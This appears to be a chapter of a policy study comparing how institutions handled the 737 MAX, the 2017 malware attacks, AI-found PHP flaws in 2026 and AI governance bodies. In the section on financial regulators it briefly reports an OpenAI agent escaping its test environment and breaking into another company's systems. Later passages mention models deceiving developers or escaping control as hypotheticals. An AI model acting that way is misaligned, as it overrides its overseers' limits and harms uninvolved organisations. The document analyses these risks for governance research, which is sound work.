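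The FAA certified the MAX 10 before Canada or Europe had. Boeing hoped they would follow within months, according to Ostrower's *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in "months"*. EASA approved the 737 MAX 9 eight months after the FAA in 2018, before either crash, so a gap of that length does not prove that Europe trusts the FAA less than it used to. EASA's work during the gap is more revealing, and for the MAX 10 it planned to verify Boeing's revised safety analyses itself.

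The FAA has also become quicker to act. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded affected aircraft the next day. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA pledged to exchange more information on safety oversight and to share operational data for writing rules. EASA's current director, Florian Guillermet, wants the authorities to "speak with one voice" but said they needed to address differences in how they certify aircraft, according to CAPA's *FAA and EASA reaffirm commitment to cooperation*. Other pairs of regulators have also kept their arrangements going. The UK CAA's *Updated TIP signed between the CAA and ANAC Brazil* (2026) reports that Britain and Brazil signed new procedures in April 2026 for accepting each other's work.

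### Why the system held

Several bodies acted together without a new treaty or a summit, though China did not fully take part. Trust in the FAA fell and regulators repeated expensive work, but no country left ICAO and no rival certification system appeared.

One reason is that the rules for investigating accidents did not depend on the FAA. Under ICAO's rules, Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the crashes on their territory. Ethiopia invited EASA to take part, and investigators read the flight recorders in Paris with American officials and Boeing present. Regulators who disagreed about whether the aircraft should fly soon had the same data, which pointed clearly to MCAS. The origin of COVID-19 and the causes of the 1931 banking crisis were never as clear to the governments that had to respond.

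Each regulator could also close its airspace to the aircraft without anyone's permission. Boeing needed access to all the large markets, so it had to answer EASA's questions as well as the FAA's. The bilateral agreements helped because they had always let the importing regulator examine an aircraft more closely, so Europe could trust the FAA less without leaving its agreement.

All of this depended largely on engineers and test pilots outside the United States. EASA, Canada and Brazil had kept theirs while they mostly accepted the FAA's work, because they certified their own manufacturers' aircraft. Without that expertise, EASA could only have accepted the FAA's judgment again in 2020 or kept the aircraft grounded.

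## Software attacks in 2017 and AI-found software flaws in 2026

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because they knew where every aircraft was. Nobody has a list of every computer running a flawed piece of software, and the people running it may not know they have it. Once a flaw becomes public, someone has to warn millions of owners and get them to install a fix, called a patch, before attackers reach them. Governments faced this problem in 2017, when two attacks spread around the world within seven weeks, and again in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding flaws. Both times, the agencies that issue warnings worked together fairly well, but agreeing on rules for the states and companies that create the danger was much harder.

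### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on Windows computers, demanded at least $300 in bitcoin, and copied itself to other machines without anyone clicking anything. It relied on an attack tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch for current versions of Windows in March, so most victims had two months to protect themselves. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries over the first weekend. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $4 billion.

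In England the attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in the National Health Service (NHS) and forced them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government later estimated that it cost the NHS £92 million. The damage could have been much worse, but on the first evening Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, registered a web address he had found in WannaCry's code, and doing so turned out to switch the malware off.

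NotPetya followed on 27 June. Hackers had hidden it in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way to recover their files even if they paid. It spread from Ukrainian offices through the networks of multinational companies, using the same NSA tool and stolen passwords. At Chernobyl, staff had to measure radiation by hand because the automatic monitors were offline. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million, and the drug company Merck lost about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

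Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in October 2016, seven months before WannaCry. The centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and took over work previously shared by several bodies. During WannaCry it led the technical response, published advice and circulated Hutchins's findings. But the National Audit Office found that the NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack, so it was not immediately clear who should lead the response in hospitals. Some staff used WhatsApp because their email was down. Central expertise helped a good deal in explaining the attack, but it had done very little to get hospital computers patched beforehand.

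Other governments soon built similar centres. Australia reorganised its own in July 2018, Canada opened one that October, and in November the United States created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) out of an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security. These plans did not come only from the two attacks, and the British model was already available to copy. But within eighteen months several allied countries each had one main agency to contact, which made it easier for them to issue warnings together.

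### Two tracks at the United Nations

Governments had been discussing rules for cyberspace at the UN since 2004, mostly in small Groups of Governmental Experts, which worked by consensus and dissolved after one or two years. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies to cyberspace. In 2015 its successor proposed eleven voluntary norms for states. They include not damaging each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime and encouraging people to report software flaws responsibly.

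The next group had 25 members and held its last session from 19 to 23 June 2017, five weeks after WannaCry. The session ended without a report, four days before the NotPetya attack. Western members wanted the text to confirm that the law on self-defence, countermeasures and the conduct of war covers cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China reportedly opposed it too.

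The breakdown led to two rival processes. In December 2018 the General Assembly voted 119 to 46 for a Russian resolution creating a working group open to every UN member. The same month it voted 138 to 12 for an American resolution setting up another group of 25 experts. Many countries voted for both. The two groups reported within three months of each other in 2021, and both endorsed the 2015 norms, so the split damaged the substance less than people had feared. A second open working group then ran until July 2025, when governments agreed to replace it with a single permanent mechanism. The new mechanism is open to all states, decides by consensus and will review its own work every five years.

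Eight years after NotPetya, governments had a single forum again, but no new binding rules on what states may do to each other's computers. They also had a global directory of officials to contact in an emergency, which is useful for warnings. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a treaty on cybercrime, but it mainly helps police exchange evidence about criminals.

Governments centralised at home while their international talks split, partly because a government can merge its own agencies without asking anyone abroad. Another reason is that a strict rule against hoarding flaws, or against attacks that spill over borders, would have limited what the negotiating states could do. The NSA had reportedly kept the Windows flaw secret for more than five years so that it could use it, and the United States and Britain concluded that the Russian military had launched NotPetya. The notification treaty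 after Chernobyl had required much less of states than either rule would have.

Attribution was also slow. Britain and the United States formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, in each case more than seven months after the attack. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility, and by then they could treat the findings as political.

The experts' group was temporary, so after it failed, governments had no UN forum on software attacks when NotPetya spread. A permanent forum would have met sooner, but Russia could still have vetoed any criticism of a Russian attack. Rivalry probably explains more of the split than institutional weakness does.

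### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided not to release its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), reports that Anthropic described the model as unusually good at finding software flaws, developing ways to exploit them and carrying out long cyber operations under controlled conditions.

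Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software used to take a specialist weeks or months, and the shortage of such specialists protected a lot of old code. A model with similar skill can read far more code than a human team, and its operator can run many copies at once. Defenders benefit from this too, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade owners to install it. A capable model can also compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch fixes, so owners have less time to install it safely.

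Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before others had similar tools. By June it had extended the programme to more companies and to other countries, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic chose the partners, much as the Federal Reserve chose which central banks received dollars in 2008, although the Federal Reserve is a public body.

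American agencies got access to Anthropic's Mythos in an odd order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that in April White House officials were nevertheless discussing government use of the model. The NSA was already using it. CISA, which is supposed to help protect banks and power plants, was not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By July CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in government code (Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026)). Federal technology officials had meanwhile complained privately that the White House's cyber office had not adequately briefed them on how to use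 the model. It's unclear whether CISA had to wait because of its own condition, the government's quarrel with Anthropic or the company's choice of partners.

### Why financial bodies moved early

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in early May that AI was already fuelling cyberattacks on financial institutions. In June its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system" and called for urgent international cooperation. She also pointed out that patching costs money, which some governments would have to find in tight budgets (Stan, 2026, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*).

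In August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the G20's Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate threat to the global financial system. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, describes Bailey's argument as largely economic, because AI can change the speed, scale and cost of an attack. Bailey cited a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems. He also warned that many countries have no system for managing how financial firms use advanced models, and that the sector depends on a handful of technology suppliers. If one of them fails, its customers may have no alternative.

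In October the G7's finance ministers approved tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated AI attack on banks and practise making decisions, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). A similar exercise in the NHS might have exposed the confusion over who was in charge before WannaCry did.

Financial bodies responded early partly because they already existed to handle this kind of problem. The Board's members meet regularly, its mandate covers risks that cross borders, and banks already have to satisfy supervisors about their resilience. Failed payment systems were already the finance ministers' business, so nobody had to decide whether AI was. Regulators also remember 2008 and know that a problem at one bank can frighten depositors at others. Bailey was able to ask Anthropic to brief the Board on Mythos without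 a new treaty or institution.

But a warning and a drill are easy to agree on. Bailey's letter did not require anyone, including AI companies, to act. The exercises also involve only seven rich countries and not China, which belongs to the G20 and the Board. In the terms of Kingdon's successors, the financial bodies had passed quickly through the agenda window but had hardly entered the decision window.

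### CISA and the vulnerability databases before October

CISA had clearly been weakened. Its staff fell 28%, from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, and its acting director said the following March that it had shrunk further during a government shutdown, according to MeriTalk. Many of those who left were senior career officials, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The Trump administration said the reductions would return the agency to its original mission. It accused CISA of taking part in censorship and proposed cutting about $700 million more from its funding in the 2027 budget, ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports.

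The government was also trying to rebuild CISA. In March the agency announced plans to hire more than 300 people, even though the budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 posts. In June the homeland security secretary said that rebuilding would take about a year once the Senate had confirmed a director. In an August letter, House Democrats asked congressional auditors to investigate the cuts because "little is known" about their effect on CISA's work (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). The Democrats opposed the cuts, so this admission is more credible than their claim that the agency might be unable to do its job.

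CISA also pays for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which numbers each publicly known flaw so that a bank in Brazil and a security company in Japan know they are talking about the same one. In April 2025 the contract with MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs the programme, came within about a day of expiring before CISA extended it for eleven months (The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*). By then rival organisations were forming to replace the programme, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*, and the EU opened its own database the following month. CISA then found more durable funding. The programme's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social.

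That scare mainly damaged trust. A second American service, the National Vulnerability Database, could not keep up with the number of flaws submitted. The database adds details to CVE entries, such as how severe a flaw is and which products it affects. NIST (2026), the government standards agency that runs it, reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog remained. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and gave up on scheduling most of that backlog.

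The database's output was higher than ever, and it had weakened only relative to its incoming work. None of the five usual indicators of decay would have shown this. AI could weaken other institutions in the same way, even without budget cuts, if it produces more incidents or evidence than their staff can examine.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a free programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. In October 2026 its developers had to fix two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server. The flaws were in parts of PHP that handle nearly every request, so a careless fix could have broken many sites.

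In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, describes a delay in fixing one flaw. A developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from PHP's first outside security audit in years. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit the flaw. The security team developed several possible repairs, each with serious drawbacks. Because the team worked by consensus, it could not choose between them, and work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

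A security company called Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August it reported a way to take over servers. The flaw had the same underlying cause as the problem from 2024. OpenAI independently reported the cause the same day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack later that month. The foundation's staff made the repair their top priority, eventually working through weekends. They could do this partly because the foundation had set up a security team in May and hired two more people in July and September.

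The companies and developers followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which people who know about a flaw keep it secret until an agreed date, then publish the patch and the details together. OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others prepared protections in advance. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), the secrecy mattered more than usual because AI models can now produce working attacks so quickly.

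The secrecy held for ten weeks but failed two days before the planned release. On 20 October the CVE numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies spread after the company deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. According to the foundation, early that morning the security company Chainguard broke the agreement by giving its customers software containing the patch. Attackers could then study the patch while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

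Governments reacted the same day. The NSA and FBI told organisations to update PHP at once or take their systems offline (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). CISA published an alert, which later linked to advice from its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and elsewhere. Central banks were monitoring the threat, according to Morina (2026), in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, so the precautions caused most of the visible disruption in the first days.

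Attackers made thousands of attempts in the first week, and nearly all apparently failed. Two security companies announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. The first good evidence came from decoy servers that the AI company Perplexity had set up (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry nine years earlier, called it the best confirmation he had seen. On 26 October CISA added the PHP flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are using and gave federal civilian agencies until that Thursday to install the patch.

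Many other owners were slower to install the patch, and little had changed in this respect since WannaCry. About 10 million of 42 million PHP services on the internet (24%) had the patch after six days, according to figures in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). Researchers at Cisco thought that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched, partly because the developers no longer support old versions.

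### How much of this was AI?

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI calls the PHP flaws one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and says advanced AI found them before attackers did. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to the company's *Patch the Planet*. The dates support much of OpenAI's account. The attack had been a theoretical concern for two years but was demonstrated within twelve days of the start of Calif's audit, and several teams with AI tools reached the same result within weeks.

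However, AI did not discover the original weakness. A human developer had seen signs of it in 2024, and Calif credited another researcher with first finding the flaw and developing an attack. PHP's developers had also scanned their code with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, apparently without learning how serious the problem was. AI-assisted researchers seem to have proved the danger and forced a decision. There is little public evidence on whether the attackers also used AI.

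AI also added to the developers' workload. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helped sort the reports, but a person still made each decision. PHP had a more urgent need for people who could decide how to fix flaws than for another way to find them.

### Whether the cuts at CISA mattered

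Nothing in the public record shows that CISA's losses slowed the response to the PHP flaws. Its alert came out on the day of the patch, and the order to federal agencies followed five days later, while experts were still arguing about whether any attack had worked. Lindsey Cerkovnik, the agency's vulnerability response chief, was about to leave (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*), but she was not due to start her new job until November.

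This doesn't show that the cuts were harmless. Helping a small water company find out whether it runs an unsupported version of PHP takes many more people than publishing an alert, and a shrunken agency would have to ration that kind of help first. Nobody has published a comparison of how many such organisations CISA reached in October with how many it would have reached two years earlier. The emergency was also an easy test in some ways, since private companies and volunteers had found the flaws and written the patch, and the attacks were slow to work. CISA would have had to do more in a crisis like WannaCry, when there was no warning and hospitals were already failing.

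The PHP case does show that a weakened public agency can still do its part when others have the capacity it lacks. But the arrangement was fragile because it depended on a foundation whose staff worked around the clock and on companies keeping a secret when they faced no evident penalty for revealing it.

### Warnings without rules on release

| Task in 2026 | Who did it | Coordinated across borders? |
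|---|---|---|
| Repairing PHP | Developers, with help from AI and security companies | Yes, until the last two days |
| Warning owners | National cyber agencies | Yes, mainly among allies |
| Installing the patch | Each owner | No, and often slowly |
| Rehearsing attacks on banks | G7 finance ministries | Planned |
| Deciding who may use the strongest models | Anthropic and OpenAI | No |

None of the joint measures set conditions for releasing an AI model. Warnings help every country that receives them, and the sender loses almost nothing by sharing them unless it wanted to keep the flaw for its own spies. A rule on release would cost developers money and might slow down one country's companies while their rivals carried on. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, so the United States and China would have the most to lose from such a rule, and their agreement would also matter most.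 The United States and Russia were in the same position over the Swiss amendment on nuclear safety.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos gave defenders some time, but probably not much. Four months later, Calif was using an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP. OpenAI also restricts access to its specialised cyber models, but neither company can make a competitor do the same.

Companies have started to write some of the missing rules. The day after the patch, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a five-stage plan, based on the PHP case, for handling flaws that AI finds. The plan lets the software's maintainers decide who should learn of a flaw first. That seems sensible, and other companies may copy it, as nuclear operators copied INPO after Chernobyl. But the plan applies only after a model has found a flaw, and it binds only those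 who choose to follow it. On 23 October, two days after the emergency patch, details of another serious PHP flaw became public, and the developers were still preparing a fix in mid-November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

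## The institutions available for AI in 2026

The cyber agencies that warned the world about PHP had been doing similar work for years. Institutions made for AI are much newer, and several took shape in July 2026. That month, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a network of government AI institutes met in Seoul around the time it finished its first joint guidance on testing, and China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of a new world organisation for AI. In the same month, an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems, the incident that Andrew Bailey later raised with the G20.

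### Finding out what an AI system did

No worldwide body had the authority to investigate an AI incident. The nearest equivalents were the AI security institutes. Ten government bodies belonged to a network that the United States had founded in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. They came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member.

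The institutes depend heavily on what developers choose to show them. Chatham House finds that public agencies mostly lack the computing power to evaluate the most capable models independently, and cannot make companies disclose all their training data, model designs or safety results. In the imagined payments outage, an institute would probably have needed the developer's consent to examine the agent's logs. Most developers would cooperate after a four-day outage, but they would decide what to hand over.

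AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's new guidance for outside evaluators on how to define the purpose of a test, keep results comparable, draw out everything a model can do and record what happened. Governments cannot easily accept each other's tests until they test in similar ways, so the guidance is useful groundwork for the kind of trust that European regulators once placed in the FAA. But it does not include verdicts on particular models, and the members had not yet settled best practice for AI agents or how much to publish. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about methods, while holding back details that could help someone build weapons or get round a model's safeguards.

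Detecting AI incidents was mostly left to companies and journalists. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, keeps a public database of AI incidents, but it relies on press reports and so misses anything a company has kept quiet. At their 2026 summit in France, G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. AI had no good equivalent of the monitors at Forsmark, which detected the Chernobyl fallout without Soviet cooperation.

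### Bringing governments together

Governments had a forum for discussing AI in the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Its co-chairs then published a summary of the discussions rather than a text negotiated by governments. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, report that Secretary-General António Guterres also announced a Global Fund for AI, a pledge on child safety and a network for training people in poorer countries. He is due to leave office at the end of 2026, so much of this will depend on his successor.

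The Dialogue has a companion body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations, 2026). The panel reviews existing research and publishes a report every year, but its mandate does not include testing models. In its preliminary findings, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a Canada-based research institute.

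The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel for three years from 12 February 2026, with two countries abstaining and 72 of the UN's 193 members not voting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing the appointment. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN can evidently create an AI body over American objections, but the panel will find it harder to assess American models if the US government opposes its work.

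Hickok and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy see growing international agreement on an approach to AI based on human rights. The center had itself proposed an international AI panel. The speeches after the vote suggest less agreement. China wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, while Britain stressed the panel's independence and scientific rigour. The two aims are compatible, but a panel with limited time would have to divide it between them.

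### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China was also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation for cooperation and global governance on AI. Guterres attended the ceremony.

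Eight more countries joined WAICO within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, 16 of them in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 country. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The organisation's priorities are to build AI skills in poorer countries, match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and support the UN's work. Its stated aims include reducing risks, but none of the three priorities covers responding to an incident.

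Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans for WAICO with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly its founding text emphasised various principles, and combined five of these scores:

$$\text{orientation} = (\text{sovereignty} + \text{development} + \text{openness}) - (\text{rights} + \text{safety})$$

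WAICO scored +2, the EU AI Act −2, and the UN's panel and Dialogue 0. The index leans slightly positive, because a text that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1, but this bias is too small to explain the four-point gap between WAICO and the EU AI Act. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO is the only standing body that combines membership open to every state, no test of political values and an agenda centred on development.

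Their paper, a draft from June 2026, predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, that it would impose no political conditions, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which ties membership to democratic values. All three predictions look right so far, though they were fairly safe by then. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, and Kenya is in both WAICO and the network of AI institutes. In a crisis these countries could carry information between WAICO and the other bodies, if both sides trusted them to.

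### Rules and who could enforce them

Guey and colleagues also scored each institution's formal structure, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Institution or text | Created | What it produces | Machinery, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | Non-binding principles | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | Voluntary code for developers | 3 |
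| Network of AI institutes | 2024 | Guidance on testing | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | Binding treaty | 4 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Binding law with fines | 5 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 2025 | Scientific reports and meetings | 3 |
| WAICO | 2026 | Planned training and technology sharing | 1 before the signing |

The signed agreement probably raises WAICO's score to at least 3, since WAICO now has a charter, a secretariat in its structure and a list of members. But the score measures organisation more than power. The OECD Principles score 4 even though nobody can penalise a government for ignoring them.

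The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. It exempts national security, lets each government decide how to cover private companies and sets no fines.

That left the EU AI Act as the only joint arrangement with serious penalties, and it was only partly in effect. It became law in August 2024, but most provisions were to apply two years later, as *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) noted when the European Parliament passed the Act. In mid-July 2026, the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was still a few weeks away, due to begin in August. In November 2025, the Commission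 had also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by up to 16 months.

Most large developers had agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how to meet the AI Act's requirements. The code is voluntary, and Chatham House considers it vulnerable to political pressure. Chatham House also finds that other countries have not copied the Act in the way many people in Brussels expected. The EU can still close a large market to a dangerous model, much as EASA closed European airspace to the 737 MAX. But Boeing needed European regulators' approval to sell aircraft there, while an AI developer may be able to keep a model out of Europe for a time and sell it everywhere else.

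### A study of more than a hundred institutions

The institutions in the table are only the best known. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the first systematic study of the whole field. An earlier paper, Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, used a new dataset covering 2015 to 2024 and set out four things to measure: roughly, how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ (diversity), how closely they connect (density) and whether any of them has authority over the others (hierarchy).

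According to Guey and colleagues' summary, the 2025 study found that no institution was clearly in charge, that the institutions were concentrated in Europe, and that the division of labour between them was weak. The concentration in Europe is awkward because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The weak division of labour could matter more in a crisis. In 2008 the main financial bodies had fairly distinct jobs, so officials broadly knew whom to call. After an AI incident, several bodies could reasonably issue principles, and each could expect another to investigate.

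The map ends before the UN panel and WAICO existed. A count of institutions also cannot show how well they work together, and it reveals little about which countries are left out. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred countries were party to none. This exclusion helps explain WAICO's appeal.

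### Withdrawals, cuts and changes of name

While these AI bodies were growing, the United States was leaving many older international organisations. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), that ordered American agencies to stop participating in and funding the organisations it covered. There were 66 of these, including 31 UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The US exit from WHO took effect the same month.

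Chatham House thinks that the withdrawals have undermined international institutions generally, and that spending cuts are worsening the UN's lack of technical capacity. WHO's losses are one example. But money was short before Trump returned to office. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution.

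The AI institutes changed too, but it is less clear that they got weaker. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the American centre to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. The institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

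These names reflect a real change in politics. Chesterman reports that many people at the 2025 AI summit in Paris thought it was more like a trade show than a meeting about managing AI. But the United States stayed in the network while leaving dozens of other bodies. A mandate focused on security could also be quite useful after a cyberattack by an AI agent, though probably less so if a chatbot had harmed children or a model had deceived its developers.

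Private spending had also come to far exceed public spending. Chatham House cites estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, about $1.4 billion a day. By its figures, the EU set aside €1 billion in total to implement and enforce the AI Act, and Britain promised its institute £100 million over two years in 2023. These comparisons overstate the problem, because a regulator can test the systems that run in data centres without building the data centres. But it does have to compete for the same engineers, and Chatham House says that agencies cannot hire enough of them.

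### Capacity lost and capacity never built

Chatham House describes international institutions as weakened, which is fair for the UN and WHO. But several of the failings it lists, such as the lack of enforcement powers and slow decisions by consensus, are much older than the recent cuts. Most of the capacity missing from AI governance had never existed.

| Function | Best available in mid-July 2026 | Main weakness | Lost or never built? |
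|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Companies, journalists and AI institutes | No worldwide duty to report incidents | Never built |
| Convene | UN, G7 and WAICO | US opposition to the UN's role; no forum that both the US and China fully backed | Partly lost |
| Draft | OECD, G7, Council of Europe and EU | Many principles, few detailed rules for the strongest models | Mostly never built |
| Verify | Network of AI institutes | Access depends largely on developers | Never built |
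| Enforce | EU and national governments | No means of acting across rival blocs | Never built |

If the United States had rejoined all 66 organisations in July 2026 and the UN had recovered all its lost funding, governments would have found it easier to meet, and WHO would have had more staff to deal with an AI-designed pathogen. But nobody would have gained the right to inspect a model in California or Hangzhou. By most of the usual indicators, AI institutions had more capacity in 2026 than in early 2023, when there were no AI security institutes, no UN panel and no EU AI Act.

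In an emergency, officials can sometimes revive lapsed capacity quickly, as the Federal Reserve did with its swap lines. Verification of AI models is closer to the case of the BIS in 1931, which had no emergency fund to revive. Governments would have to agree during the crisis on who may see a model's weights, where the inspection takes place and whether other countries must accept the result.

It also affects what an AI crisis can reveal about institutional decay. If governments fail to coordinate after an AI incident, the cuts of 2025 and 2026 may have had little to do with it, because the same failure might have happened even if the older institutions were intact. The cuts are a more plausible cause when the crisis has to be handled by a general body that used to be stronger. An AI-assisted epidemic would test WHO, and a wave of AI cyberattacks would test agencies like CISA. The response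 to a model that escaped its developer's control would depend much more on institutions that nobody had built.

### Leicht and the case for overlapping institutions

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that agreements made before a crisis are nearly impossible. The United States can regulate its own companies and wants little from other countries on AI. China could not lead a process that Washington distrusts. To make an agreement verifiable, both countries would have to give outsiders access to their most valuable models. Smaller powers lack the leverage and expertise to push the two countries to agree. Leicht also thinks governments change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU AI Act began as technical consumer regulation, but when AI became a major economic issue, national leaders reopened compromises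 their officials had made.

Other scholars think a patchwork of institutions is a good start. Klein and Patrick argue that AI raises too many kinds of problem for one body to handle, that small groups can act when the whole UN cannot, and that voluntary norms can develop before anyone agrees on a treaty. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) accept that existing institutions are weak and dysfunctional, but consider strengthening them the most realistic option.

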